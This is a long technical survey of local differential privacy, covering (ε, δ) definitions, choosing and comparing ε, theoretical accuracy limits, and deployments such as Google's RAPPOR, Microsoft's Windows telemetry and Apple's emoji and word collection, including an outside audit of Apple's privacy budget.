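The definition so far allows no exceptions, and some useful kinds of noise break it. *A Tail of Two Densities* (2019) explains why Gaussian noise (the bell curve) does not satisfy it for any ε. Suppose the true value is 0 or 1 and the phone adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4. A report y is e^((2y − 1)/32) times as likely when the true value is 1 as when it is 0, and this ratio grows without limit as y grows. It passes e, the limit for ε = 1, when y is above 16.5. A phone with a true value of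 1 sends a report that high only about once in 19,000 times, but the definition has to hold for those reports too.

The usual remedy is to add a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side:

Pr[R(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(x′) ∈ S] + δ

This is *(ε, δ)-differential privacy*, and the original definition is the case δ = 0. The Gaussian example satisfies it with ε = 1 and δ of about 3 in a million.

For the Gaussian randomiser, δ covers rare reports that reveal somewhat more than ε allows. But the inequality also holds, with ε = 0, for a randomiser that sends the raw answer with probability δ and otherwise sends nothing. If a million phones ran this randomiser with δ = 0.001, about a thousand people would send the collector their true answers. So δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people, and a small ε guarantees little privacy if δ is large.

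In return, δ allows tighter accounting. Adding up the ε values gives the worst-case privacy loss. For thirty randomised responses at ε = 1, the worst case occurs when all thirty agree with the truth, which happens to about one person in 12,000. When each report has a small ε, the worst case is so rare that δ can cover it. A hundred reports at ε = 0.1 add up to 10, but a result called advanced composition lowers the total to about 6.3 with δ at one in a million. It gives no saving for the thirty reports at ε = 1. Dwork stresses in *Differential privacy* that accurate accounting matters for usefulness, since a system that overestimates its privacy loss adds more noise than it needs.

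### Choosing a value

The mathematics does not determine the value of ε. Critics have long complained that the choice is arbitrary, that nobody knows what a given value means for a real person, and that practitioners would do better with methods that are easier to explain. In *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, Cyffers (2025) replies that the difficulty lies in privacy itself. The risk to a person depends on what others already know and what they might do with the result, and every honest method has to estimate that. Methods that avoid the question by removing names or comparing datasets for similarity have repeatedly failed. Cyffers adds that people also struggle to say how accurate a classifier must be for a given job, but still measure its accuracy.

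The 2003 result already gives one way to choose ε. The collector decides what jump in belief would be unacceptable and works back to a limit on ε. If a 5% suspicion must never reach 50%, γ has to be below 19 and ε below about 2.9. If a 1% suspicion must never reach 10%, ε has to be below about 2.4. Deciding which jumps are unacceptable is a judgement about harm, and a sensible limit for favourite colours would be reckless for HIV status. Doctors, regulators or users can discuss that judgement without knowing any mathematics. The collector can then use the standard-error formula to check whether it has enough people for a useful answer.

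Cyffers argues that the same ε can give very different protection depending on the number of possible answers. The coin version of randomised response has ε = ln 3 and tells the truth 75% of the time. With 3,790 emoji to choose from, the k-ary version with the same ε reports a false one 99.92% of the time. To tell the truth 75% of the time, it needs an ε of about 9.3, which most researchers would call very weak. Yet at that ε, an observer with no prior idea which emoji somebody used would be wrong a quarter of the time.

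The argument holds only if the observer knows little about the person. If an observer had already narrowed the choice to two emoji and then saw a report naming one of them, the odds that the person chose that one would be more than 11,000 to 1. So a large ε may protect people from strangers but not from a spouse or employer.

Cyffers also says that the order of magnitude of ε matters and its exact value does not. That is reasonable when comparing 0.1, 10 and 1,000, but less helpful for the values in the table above, where a 1% suspicion can rise to at most 2.7% at ε = 1 and at most 97% at ε = 8.

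The warning against treating ε as a score to minimise is harder to dispute, because researchers can get a small ε by protecting less. For instance, a system that predicts whether people click on an advert can protect the clicks and treat everything else about the users as public. Its ε is then small, even though the public facts reveal the clicks if the predictions are accurate. When no method gives useful results at a modest ε, the task itself may be to find out what people want to hide, in which case no other privacy method would help either.

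### Comparing two epsilons

A published ε means little until one knows what x stands for in the definition. It might be one record, one day of data or everything a person holds, and this choice is the *unit of privacy*. Suppose a phone sends four reports a day, each at ε = 0.5. The company could truthfully quote any of these figures for the same system:

| Unit of privacy | ε by simple addition |
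|---|---|
| One report | 0.5 |
| One day | 2 |
| A 30-day month | 60 |
| A year | 730 |

Whether the daily or the total ε matters more depends on the secret. A daily ε of 2 gives some protection to a fact about one day, such as whether somebody visited a clinic on Tuesday. It gives almost none to a lasting fact, such as whether they have epilepsy, if the phone answers that question afresh every day. A system with ε = 4 for a whole year, and no further reports, would protect the lasting fact far better even though its ε is larger.

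In federated learning the gap can be wider still, because one person may hold thousands of messages or photos. An ε that covers one message hides whether the owner typed a particular sentence, but hiding the language they write in or an illness they mention every day would take a guarantee for everything on the phone. Definitions of "neighbour" also vary, with some replacing a person's data and others adding or removing it. A replacement is one removal plus one addition, so an algorithm's ε under replacement is at most twice its ε under addition or removal.

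A local ε and a central ε are also different quantities. If n people each add Gaussian noise to their own update, the noise in the sum grows while each person's influence on it stays the same. Cyffers estimates that a local guarantee of ε then gives a central guarantee of about ε/√n. With 10,000 people, the same algorithm with the same noise could have a local ε of 10, which applies to the server, and a central ε of 0.1, which applies to outsiders who see only the combined result.

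To compare two systems, a reader needs to know the unit of privacy, the number of reports each person sends, who sees those reports, and δ. Companies have not always made such comparisons easy. According to Cyffers, Apple advertised an ε of 1 for its first system but allowed each user's phone to use up to 16 per day.

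## 2008 to 2013: proofs of what it costs to have no trusted collector

The phone maker can calculate in advance how much accuracy it will lose under the local guarantee, for example when it counts how many of a million users have epilepsy by asking each of them one question at ε = 1.

A trusted collector adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the total. The noise has variance 2/ε², so its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 1.4 people when ε = 1.

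Randomised response gives an error of about 960 people. This is the spinner's part of the variance, converted from a share into a number of people. For n people the conversion gives

standard deviation = √n · e^(ε/2) / (e^ε − 1)

which is close to √n/ε when ε is small.

The local error here is about 680 times the central one, and the gap widens as n grows. With 100 million users, the trusted collector would still be off by 1.4 people and the local one by 9,600. As a share of all users, though, the local error shrinks from about 0.1% of a million to 0.01% of 100 million. With a million users, the local error hardly matters for a trait that 300,000 of them have, but it is 12% of the count for epilepsy, which 8,000 have.

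### Why a cleverer randomiser does not help

For a yes-or-no question, no randomiser with the same ε tells the collector more than randomised response does. Take any randomiser R that satisfies the local definition, and let P₁(y) and P₀(y) be its chances of sending the report y when the true answer is "yes" and "no". Now define

Q₁(y) = (e^ε · P₁(y) − P₀(y)) / (e^ε − 1)

Q₀(y) = (e^ε · P₀(y) − P₁(y)) / (e^ε − 1)

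Q₁ and Q₀ are both probability distributions, because each sums to 1 over all reports and the local definition ensures that neither is negative. A collector can draw a random value from Q₁ when it receives a "yes" from randomised response, and from Q₀ when it receives a "no". Multiplying out shows that this value follows P₁ when the true answer is "yes" and P₀ when it is "no", as if the phone had run R. The collector could therefore calculate from randomised response anything it could calculate from R's reports.

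Two cases show how much the collector might gain from a better way of using those reports than Warner's correction. In the first, none of a million users has epilepsy. In the second, 1,000 of the million, picked at random, have it. The collector should expect 268,941 "yes" reports in the first case and 269,403 in the second, a difference of 462. Each total has a standard deviation of about 443, so even the best possible guess about which case is true is wrong about 30% of the time. A method that always came within 500 of the right count would always tell the two cases apart, so every one-round method must miss by 500 or more at least 30% of the time in one of them.

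Beimel, Nissim and Omri (2008) proved in *Distributed Private Data Analysis* that when n people take part and ε is at most 1, any one-round local method of counting "yes" answers has a fixed chance, regardless of n, of an error of at least a constant times √n/ε. Earlier work had implied a lower bound of order √n, without the factor of 1/ε.

Their proof also compares a case where every true answer is "no" with one where each person has a "yes" with a small probability α of about 1/(ε√n), so about √n/ε people have one. A single report barely distinguishes the cases, because the person's answer is probably "no" in both, and if it is not, the privacy bound limits how much the report can reveal. The probabilities of the report in the two cases differ by a factor of only about 1 + αε, or 1 + 1/√n, so each report moves the collector's evidence up or down by about 1/√n on a logarithmic scale. These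 moves largely cancel, as in a random walk, and after n reports the evidence has typically moved by only about 1. The collector therefore often has to give the same answer in both cases, although the true counts differ by about √n/ε.

### Repeated questions and encrypted totals

A collector could also question the same people over many rounds, within the same total ε. Beimel and colleagues dealt with this by splitting a method with ℓ rounds into ℓ one-round methods and adding up the evidence, which gives a weaker lower bound on the error, of order √n/(ε · ℓ · √log ℓ). For a million people at ε = 1 and a thousand rounds, the expression is less than one person, so a long enough exchange might still match a trusted collector. *Optimal Lower Bound for Differentially Private Multi-party Aggregation* (Chan, Shi and Song, 2012) ruled that out by proving a lower bound of order √n for any number of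 rounds.

*Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (2026) builds on a 2019 result by Joseph and colleagues to prove the full √n/ε lower bound for any number of rounds when ε is small. In a two-candidate election, if the leader's margin is below a constant times √n/ε, no local method can reliably name the winner, even by questioning every voter repeatedly. The same limit applies to counting, because an accurate count would reveal the winner.

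All these limits assume that privacy must hold against a collector with unlimited computing power. Beimel and colleagues describe a way around them in which each phone adds a little noise to its answer and encrypts the result, and the phones then jointly decrypt only the total. For a million users at ε = 1, the error is a few dozen people. But privacy then depends on encryption that a powerful enough computer could break, and on no more than half of the phones colluding. Without such encryption, phones could still beat the √n limit by exchanging messages with each other over a few rounds, but protecting against the same amount of collusion would take more than 125 billion messages.

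Local privacy increases the error far more for some questions than for counting. Suppose each phone holds the name of its owner's favourite app, and the company wants to know how many different apps are somebody's favourite. One person can change that number by at most 1, so a trusted collector needs no more noise than for the epilepsy count. *On Distributed Differential Privacy and Counting Distinct Elements* (Chen, Ghazi and colleagues, 2020) proved that every one-round local method has an error of order n when ε is constant. Ignoring the reports and answering "zero" does about as well. Raising ε reduces the error little until ε reaches about ln n, which is 13.8 for a million people. Slightly above that, the error can fall to order √n.

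### How many people a private sample is worth

The count concerns a fixed group of people, but surveys usually use a sample to learn about a population. For surveys, Duchi and colleagues expressed the effect of local privacy as a reduction in effective sample size. When ε is below 1, n people who answer privately provide as much information as at most about nε² people who answer openly.

Their argument measures how much evidence a report gives about which of two populations it came from. Let Δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two populations give to any event. If 30% of one population and 31% of the other have a trait, Δ is 0.01. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is the average amount by which a report moves the logarithm of the odds towards the true population. Duchi and colleagues proved that, for any ε-locally private randomiser, the divergences in the two directions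 add up to at most

min(4, e^(2ε)) · (e^ε − 1)² · Δ²

For small ε, each person's report provides evidence of about ε²Δ². The collector needs total evidence of about 1 to reach a reliable conclusion, which requires at least about 1/(ε²Δ²) people. An ordinary survey about a common trait needs about 1/Δ² people, fewer by a factor of 1/ε².

The rule is an upper limit that leaves out constant factors, and the formula for randomised response gives the actual figures. The table shows how large an ordinary survey would have to be to match the precision of a million randomised answers.

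| ε | Upper limit nε² | Trait that half the population has | Trait that 0.8% have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 79 |
| 0.5 | 250,000 | 60,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 214,000 | 8,500 |

Randomising answers loses so much accuracy for rare traits because ordinary surveys measure them very precisely. An honest "yes" proves that somebody has the trait, whereas a randomised "yes" may come from somebody without it.

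The loss is greater when the collector wants many numbers at once. In many problems with d unknown numbers, n people under local privacy give only about as much accuracy as nε²/d people would in an ordinary survey. For example, a collector may want to estimate the share of people who choose each of d possible answers to a question. An ordinary survey has a total squared error, summed over all d shares, below 1/n. Duchi and colleagues proved that for ε up to 1/4 and a large enough sample, the best local method has a total of order d/(nε²). With 100 possible answers and ε = 0.25, a million people give about as much accuracy as 625 would in an ordinary survey. The error in each share need not grow with the length of the list, but a longer list has more shares, each with its own error. In an ordinary survey the errors on rare answers are tiny, so a longer list adds little to the total.

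By this rule, if a collector had to estimate every parameter of a million-parameter model, data from a million people at ε = 1 would give about as much information as one person's unprotected data. These bounds describe the hardest population of each kind, so a particular dataset may be easier, but they explain why model updates are much harder to protect locally than survey answers.

The error also depends on how large the values can be, because local noise has to hide the largest value a phone might report. Salaries and medical bills have no natural maximum. Duchi and colleagues studied how well one can estimate the average of a quantity whose variance is at most 1 but whose values may be arbitrarily large. Without privacy, the mean square error falls in proportion to 1/n. Under local privacy it falls only in proportion to 1/√(nε²), so halving the typical error takes 16 times as many people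 instead of four times as many.

#### Warner's method turns out to be optimal

These limits matter more because known methods come near them. For survey questions with several answers, the row-of-digits version of Warner's method has a total squared error of order d/(nε²), which matches the limit up to a constant factor. Duchi and colleagues remark that the best strategy for private surveys had been known for almost 50 years.

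"Optimal" here means optimal up to a constant factor, and constant factors matter in practice. Adding Laplace noise to each digit also gives an error of order d/(nε²). In some other problems the choice of randomiser matters much more. Duchi and colleagues later estimated the proportions of people using various drugs, and judged each method by its largest error on any drug. The method their theory identified as optimal had about a fifth of the mean square error of Laplace noise, with the same ε and the same amount of computing. Both were less accurate than an estimate from the raw data.

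### Learning from averages

Besides counts and averages, a collector may want to learn a rule from data, such as one that predicts from people's medical histories who will have a heart attack. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues worked out exactly which kinds of rule local methods can learn, using an idea from learning theory called the *statistical query*. A learner restricted to statistical queries never sees anybody's data and can only ask for the population average of some property of a person, and each answer may be off by up to a tolerance τ. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues proved that a local method can learn a class of rules with a reasonable number of people if and only if a learner can do so with a reasonable number of statistical queries, where "reasonable" means that the number grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

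A statistical query is easy to answer locally. Each phone encodes whether its owner has the property in question as +1 or −1, adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε and sends the result to the collector, which averages the reports. At ε = 1, the average of about 360,000 reports is within 0.01 of the true value 95% of the time. The collector asks new people each query, so nobody uses a privacy budget of more than ε.

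The proof in the other direction is more surprising, because it has to show that reports from individuals contain nothing that averages could not supply. The learner fakes a report as follows:

1. It runs the randomiser R on an arbitrary made-up value and gets a report w.
2. It uses statistical queries to estimate p(w), the chance that a random member of the population would send w. It already knows q(w), the chance that the made-up value produces w.
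3. It keeps w with probability p(w)/(e^ε · q(w)), and otherwise starts again.

The local definition guarantees that p(w) is at most e^ε · q(w), so the probability in step 3 never exceeds 1. The accepted reports have the same distribution as real ones, apart from small errors in the estimates. The learner needs an average of e^ε attempts for each fake report, or about 2.7 at ε = 1. Faking is slower when privacy is weak, because a report that reveals a lot about one person is hard to imitate without that person's data.

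### Parity: easy for a trusted collector, hopeless locally

Suppose each person has answered 100 yes-or-no questions, with answers as random as coin tosses. A hidden rule uses some of the questions and labels a person 1 if they said "yes" to an odd number of those, and 0 otherwise. Such a rule is called a *parity function*. The collector sees the answers and labels and has to find out which questions the rule uses. There are 2^100 possible selections, or about 10^30.

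With exact data the task is easy, because each person supplies one equation in 100 unknowns, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The equations from slightly more than 100 people are usually enough to find the rule.

A trusted collector can do nearly as well while protecting each person. The algorithm by Kasiviswanathan and colleagues draws a small random sample, including each person with probability ε/4, then solves the sampled equations and publishes a random choice from the rules that fit. A person's equation affects the result only if that person is sampled, and if it is consistent with the others, it at most halves the set of rules that fit. An equation that contradicts the others is a greater privacy risk, because it leaves the algorithm with no rule to publish. To disguise such cases, the algorithm gives no answer half the time, whatever the data. By their formula, about 1,200 people are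 enough at ε = 1 for one run to find the rule nearly half the time, and repeated runs with new people make success almost certain.

Local methods fail because averages reveal almost nothing about parity. If the collector asks how often the label matches the parity of some selection of questions, the answer is 50% for every wrong selection, even one that differs from the right one by a single question. For any query with tolerance τ, at most about 1/τ² possible selections would give an answer noticeably different from the one random labels would give. With 100 questions and τ = 0.001, each query therefore tests at most about a million of the 10^30 selections. A theorem shows that, for d questions, no learner can succeed with at most 2^(d/3) queries of tolerance 2^(−d/3) or larger. When d is 100, the learner needs more than about ten billion queries, or answers accurate to better than one part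 in ten billion. The number of people a local method needs therefore grows exponentially with d, whereas for a trusted collector it grows in proportion to d.

Parity is an artificial task, and most practical learning methods are less fragile. The usual methods for grouping similar records or training simple classifiers can run on averages alone. Federated learning also works from an average of the phones' updates. The equivalence therefore does not rule out training a model under local differential privacy, but training may still need a very large number of people, because "reasonable" allows for that.

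### What more rounds of questions add

In a one-round method, the collector fixes all its questions before it receives any report. With several rounds, it can use early reports to choose later questions. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues invented the *masked parity* task to show that this can make an enormous difference. Half of the people, chosen at random, each hold a clue showing whether the hidden rule uses one particular question. The other half hold parity labels as before, but one hidden bit determines whether all of their labels are reversed. The collector has to find both the rule and the bit.

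Two rounds are enough for the collector to work out the rule from the clues and then ask the other half whether their labels match it. With only one round, the collector has to ask about the labels before it knows the rule, so it has to learn parity, which requires exponentially many people. One round is still enough to predict labels somewhat better than chance, using only the clues.

The gains on more natural tasks are smaller. To find a median, such as the screen time that half of users exceed, a collector can ask some people whether they are above four hours, then ask others about a higher or lower figure depending on the answers, without asking anyone twice. The number of people needed grows with log B, where B is the number of possible values. *Lightweight Protocols for Distributed Private Quantile Estimation* (2025) proves that for small ε and a fixed accuracy, one-round methods need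 a number that grows with (log B)². The proof turns a one-round method for the median into one that estimates the whole distribution, which was already known to require many people.

The gain is larger for social networks. Suppose each of n people knows only their own friends, and the collector wants to count triangles, which are groups of three mutual friends. The unit of privacy is a single friendship. The best one-round methods have a worst-case error of order n². Chen and Peng (2026) reduce this to order n^1.5 with a second round in *The Power of Interaction in Locally Edge-Private Subgraph Counting*. For a network of 10,000 people, this lowers the error from 100 million to one million, before constant factors.

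In the first round of their method, the phones report friendships by randomised response, and the server publishes a noisy map of the network. Each phone then compares the map with its owner's real friendships, calculates how much each mistake changes the number of triangles on the map, and sends the total correction with Laplace noise added. The corrections cancel the largest part of the error, and the rest comes from pairs of mistakes in the same triangle. Chen and Peng proved that no number of further rounds can improve on n^1.5.

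That error is still too large for sparse networks, where the true number of triangles may be smaller than n^1.5. If nobody has more than d friends, a three-round version reduces the error to about √n · d, but its guarantee includes an extra factor of (log n)^7, which is in the millions for 10,000 people. The result therefore shows how the error grows but does not yet guarantee useful accuracy for networks of ordinary size.

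Extra rounds of questioning often bring no important gain in accuracy. Liu, Chang and Hu (2026), in *Sharp Critical Rates for Locally Private Distribution Estimation*, studied how to estimate a whole distribution, such as the share of users below every possible level of screen time. They proved that the best achievable squared error, averaged over all levels, is of order (log N)²/N, where N = nε² and n is the number of people. A one-round method achieves this order, and questioning people repeatedly within the same total ε cannot improve on it. At ε = 1 with a million people, (log N)² is about 190, so the squared error is far larger for a whole distribution than for a single share. *Local Node Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a similar result for counting the friendships in a network when the guarantee covers a person's entire list of friends. The limits on accuracy are of the same order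 for one round as for any fixed number of rounds.

Using several rounds is also harder in practice, because the collector has to wait for each set of reports and the phones have to remain reachable. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues observed that most of the practical advantages of local methods apply only to those that use a single round.

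## 2014 to 2017: browsers and phones begin to report randomised data

Companies with millions of users can best tolerate the error that local noise adds. Google, Apple and Microsoft all introduced locally private data collection between 2014 and 2017.

### Chrome's homepages

Some malicious software changes a browser's homepage or search engine without the user's consent. To identify the worst of this software, Google needed to know which homepages Chrome users had, but a person's homepage can identify or embarrass them. In *RAPPOR*, Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014) describe the system Google built for this. They wanted to avoid relying on a trusted third party or keeping a database of contributors that somebody might steal. RAPPOR collected data only from some of the users who had agreed to send usage statistics, and about 14 million of them reported each day.

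For homepages, a browser prepared its report in three steps:

1. **Encoding.** The browser starts with a row of 128 zeros. Two hash functions each turn the homepage's address into a position in the row, and the browser writes a 1 at those positions.
2. **The permanent noisy answer.** For each digit, the browser writes a 1 with probability 3/8, a 0 with probability 3/8, and the true digit with probability 1/4. It stores this noisy row and reuses it for as long as the homepage stays the same.
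3. **Fresh noise.** For each report, the browser makes a new row from the stored one. It sends a 1 with probability 75% where the stored digit is 1, and with probability 50% where it is 0.

After all three steps, a position that truly holds a 1 produces a 1 in 65.6% of reports, and a position that holds a 0 does so in 59.4%. One report therefore reveals little, but Google could also collect many reports from the same browser, so RAPPOR has two values of ε. Let h be the number of hash functions (2 here) and f the chance that step 2 ignores the true digit (3/4 here). Two homepages can differ in at most 2h positions, and the stored row satisfies the local definition with

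ε∞ = 2h · ln((1 − f/2) / (f/2))

which is 2.04 for the homepage settings. Everything the browser sends about that homepage comes from the stored row, so by post-processing no number of reports can exceed this limit. For a single report the formula is

ε₁ = h · ln(q\*(1 − p\*) / (p\*(1 − q\*)))

where q\* and p\* are the 65.6% and 59.4% above. This gives 0.53.

Different addresses can hash to the same positions. To help tell them apart, RAPPOR divides browsers into groups (32 in this case), each with its own hash functions. The server estimates how many browsers in each group truly had a 1 at each position, then uses regression to find which addresses on a list of candidates best explain those totals.

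Of the 8,616 candidates Google tested, fewer than 0.5% stood out from the noise. These accounted for about 85% of homepages and included 31 domains that Google had not expected. A domain had to be the homepage of about 14,000 browsers, or 0.1% of the total, to have a chance of being detected. Erlingsson and colleagues calculate that, for one-time reports at ε = ln 3, a million reports can reveal an answer that 1% of people share, and 100 million can reveal one that 0.1% share. Finding answers a tenth as common takes a hundred times as many people, as the √n limit implies.

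### Why repeated reports are the main difficulty

Step 2 makes the browser keep reusing one noisy answer. Without this step, the browser would randomise the true row afresh for every report, and a collector with enough reports could average out the noise.

If a browser sent its stored row unchanged, Google could also recognise that browser from one day to the next, because a row of 128 random digits is close to unique. The fresh noise in step 3 makes this much harder.

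A stored answer protects people only while the truth stays the same. Each new homepage needs a new noisy row, which uses more of the privacy budget. Erlingsson and colleagues give the example of asking people their age in days every day. The true answer changes daily but predictably, so a collector could eventually work out the age. Somebody with two devices also has two stored rows for the same fact. Erlingsson and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could exploit this by getting people to take part in the same collection more than once.

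Microsoft faced the same difficulty with Windows, because it wanted to know how many seconds people spent in each app, which changes all the time. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin, 2017) describes its solution, in which each device reports every six hours. Microsoft introduced it with the Windows 10 Fall Creators Update, beginning with people who test early versions, and has used it on millions of devices. The paper gives two reasons for choosing the local model: users do not have to trust the collector, and privacy law was becoming stricter.

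The method hides small changes in usage by rounding. In its simplest version, each device picks a secret random amount between zero and six hours when it is set up. It adds this amount to each usage figure, then rounds to six hours if the sum reaches six hours and to zero otherwise. Usage of 45 minutes rounds to six hours on one device in eight, so the average over all devices is still right. If usage goes from 45 to 48 minutes, the rounded figure changes on only one device in 120.

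The device also prepares a randomised yes-or-no answer for each possible rounded figure, using Warner's method at ε = 1, and reuses these answers. Each time it sends one, it first reverses the answer with probability 20%. Without these random reversals, a change from "no" to "yes" would prove that the person's usage had changed. For three million devices, the paper's formula gives an error in average usage of at most about a minute, 95% of the time.

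Ding and colleagues report an ε of 0.686 per round for a single app and 1.672 for all apps together. The total does not grow with the number of apps, because nobody can spend more than six hours per round in all of them combined. For a 20% chance of reversal, their own formula gives lower figures of 0.57 and 1.34.

The long-run guarantee is weaker than the local definition because it compares only people whose rounded figures change on the same days. It also weakens as the number of different rounded figures grows. Ding and colleagues tested this on 31 days of data from three million users of two apps. For each app, more than two million users had a rounded figure that never changed, which made them hard to tell apart. Between 1% and 5% of users had a pattern that at most one other person shared. Microsoft could see that these people's habits were irregular, but not what they were.

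### Apple's emoji, websites and new words

Apple announced in June 2016 that it would use differential privacy, but at first said little about how. Its 2017 paper *Learning with Privacy at Scale* describes three methods and explains that Apple chose the local form because it did not want to collect raw data on its servers. The system covers hundreds of millions of users and is off unless they opt in.

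To count how often people use each of 2,600 emoji, Apple has each phone pick one of 65,536 hash functions at random. The function maps the emoji to one of 1,024 positions, and the phone writes a row of 1,024 digits, with a 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else. It then flips each digit with probability 1/(e^(ε/2) + 1), which is 12% at Apple's ε of 4.

A similar row for websites that drain the battery would have 32,768 digits, which is a lot to send. The phone instead uses a public table of +1s and −1s, called a Hadamard matrix, with one line for each position in the row. It picks a column at random, looks up the entry on the line for its website's position, reverses the sign with probability 1.8%, and sends the result with the column number. Any two lines match in exactly half of the columns, so reports about other websites cancel out on average. Apple uses this method to count visits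 to 250,000 domains, again at ε = 4.

Apple has no list of new words to count from, so the phone sends a randomised version of the word along with a randomised fragment of it. The fragment includes a small code calculated from the whole word. Apple's server finds the most popular fragments, joins those with the same code into candidate words, and counts the candidates. This method found "wyd", "tryna" and "Despacito", as well as "lov" and "kno". Apple traced "lov" and "kno" to people accidentally tapping the keyboard's left-most suggestion, which contains whatever they have typed so far.

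| | Who reports | ε of one report | ε over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome homepages | About 14 million browsers | 0.53 | 2.04 while the homepage stays the same |
| Apple emoji | Hundreds of millions of users across all of Apple's uses | 4 | Grows with each further report |
| Windows app usage | Millions of devices | 0.686 for one app | Limited only among people with the same pattern of changes |

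### The best way to count many categories

RAPPOR and Apple's system both use hashing to shorten long lists of answers. Wang, Blocki and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, worked out which methods lose the least accuracy. Their formulas give the noise in the estimated count of a rare answer when n people each choose one of k categories. The last two columns show the results for a million people and 1,024 categories.

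| Method | Variance of the count, divided by n | Typical error at ε = 1 | Typical error at ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-ary randomised response | (k − 2 + e^ε) / (e^ε − 1)² | 18,600 people | 610 people |
| Row of digits, with 0s and 1s treated alike | e^(ε/2) / (e^(ε/2) − 1)² | 1,980 | 430 |
| Row of digits, optimised | 4e^ε / (e^ε − 1)² | 1,920 | 280 |
| Hashing into two groups | (e^ε + 1)² / (e^ε − 1)² | 2,160 | 1,040 |
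| Hashing, optimised | 4e^ε / (e^ε − 1)² | 1,920 | 280 |

Only the k-ary formula contains k, so only that method gets worse as the list grows longer.

The optimised row shows the refined version that the Purdue slides recommend for long lists. Wang and colleagues attribute its advantage to a better division of ε between the single 1 and the 1,023 zeros. Keeping the true 1 only half the time uses none of the budget, which leaves all of ε for keeping the zeros correct.

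A row of 1,024 digits takes little data to send, but a row of a million takes far more. With the optimised hashing method, each phone picks a random hash function that sorts all the categories into a few groups. It applies k-ary response to the groups, then sends the result with the name of the function. The collector counts the report towards every category in the reported group. Two groups are too few, because even a truthful report fits half of all categories, while too many groups bring back the problem with k-ary response. The best number is about e^ε + 1, which is 4 groups at ε = 1 and 56 at ε = 4. This gives the same accuracy as the optimised row with a much shorter message.

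Wang and colleagues found that optimised hashing had half the variance of RAPPOR at an ε of about 4, which Google used in some of its RAPPOR collections. According to *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy* (2026), the 2017 methods have the smallest possible error only for some values of ε, while two newer ones, subset selection and Hadamard response, achieve it for all values. In subset selection, the phone reports a set of categories that is more likely than chance to include the true one. Hadamard response uses shorter messages.

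### What outside researchers found in macOS

For more than a year after its announcement, Apple did not say what values of ε it used. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) worked them out from the software by decompiling Apple's code, tracing it as it ran, and reading the database where the computer stored its randomised records. They also edited the configuration files to see what changed, and typed emoji and invented words to trigger reports.

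Each record had an ε of 1 or 2, but the system also gave each type of data a daily allowance of records:

| Type of data | ε per record | Records per day | ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search suggestions in Notes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The links did not yet work on macOS, so the real maximum there was 6 a day. On iOS 10, where the allowance for new words was smaller, it was 14. The allowance renewed every day and any unused part carried over, so a device's total had no upper limit. At 16 a day, the total reaches 480 in a 30-day month. In a test version of iOS 11, the daily figure was at least 29 higher.

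These totals may be too low. The code flipped each digit for new words with probability 1/(e² + 1). If each word became a row of digits with a single 1, as in Apple's later description, changing the word changes two digits and ε is 4, which is also the value listed in the report files.

Apple rejected the conclusions. According to Unwanted Witness' *How One of Apple's Key Privacy Safeguards Falls Short*, it pointed out that users choose whether to take part, and disputed how far it could link data to a particular person. Its main objection, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple taking an immense risk with user data thanks to poor implementation*, was that the researchers had added up the ε values as though Apple could tell which records came from the same person. The researchers replied that this asks users to trust Apple, which differential privacy is meant to make unnecessary.

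The researchers have the better argument on this point. A local guarantee is meant to hold whatever happens on the server, which is why the composition rule adds up all reports about one person. Apple says that it discards IP addresses on arrival and breaks any link between records, and if it does, its analysts learn less than the totals suggest. The totals describe the worst case, though, and somebody who rarely types emoji or new words would use far less of the privacy budget.

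9to5Mac quoted Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, as saying of epsilon that "anything much bigger than one is not a very reassuring guarantee". Google had been more open than Apple. AppleInsider's *Apple's 'differential privacy' still collects too much specific data, study says* reports that Google published some of its code, and gives its epsilon for Chrome as 2 in most cases, with a lifetime limit of 8 to 9.

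Apple has since published some of its settings. Its *Differential Privacy Overview* lists an ε of 4 and two reports a day both for finding websites that drain energy in Safari and for detecting whether people want videos to play automatically, which allows a total ε of 8 a day for each. The emoji setting rose from 1 in the software that Tang and colleagues examined to 4 in Apple's 2017 description.

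### What still runs

Google has retired RAPPOR in Chrome. In one step, the team removed it from two web features because they had switched to another reporting system, according to an engineer's note, *Remove RAPPOR stat collecting code* (Kochi, 2018). Microsoft's system still appears to be in use, and Apple has extended its own to its AI features, called Apple Intelligence.

In 2025, Apple described two new uses. The first is for Genmoji, emoji that users create by typing a description such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". Apple queries randomly chosen phones to check whether a particular fragment of a description has appeared on them. A phone may send a true answer, a different fragment, or a report that nothing matched. Apple sets the noise so that it can discover a term only after hundreds of people have used it.

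The second use helps Apple to write realistic practice emails for its models without reading real ones:

1. A language model writes many artificial emails on different topics.
2. Apple converts each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that captures its topic, language and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of phones.
3. Each phone compares them with a few of its owner's recent emails and reports, with noise, which artificial one is closest.
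4. Apple keeps the artificial emails that phones choose most often, and may create variations on them for another round.

At the time, Apple used this second method only in test versions of its software. It planned to extend the method to email summaries for users who opt in, and to use the Genmoji method for its image and writing tools. The description does not give a value of ε for either method, so outsiders cannot judge how well the noise protects a single reply.

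### Measuring epsilon by attack

Tang and colleagues had to read the code to find ε. An auditor who can run the randomiser, but cannot read it, can still measure how much it leaks. The auditor picks two true values, x and x′, runs the randomiser many times on each, and applies a fixed rule that guesses from every report whether the input was x. Suppose the rule says "x" in a share T of the runs where that is correct, and in a share F of the runs where it is wrong. The local definition requires T ≤ e^ε · F, so

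ε ≥ ln(T / F)

If this lower bound is higher than the company's stated ε, the software has a fault. The test cannot prove that the software is safe, because a better guessing rule might reveal a larger leak.

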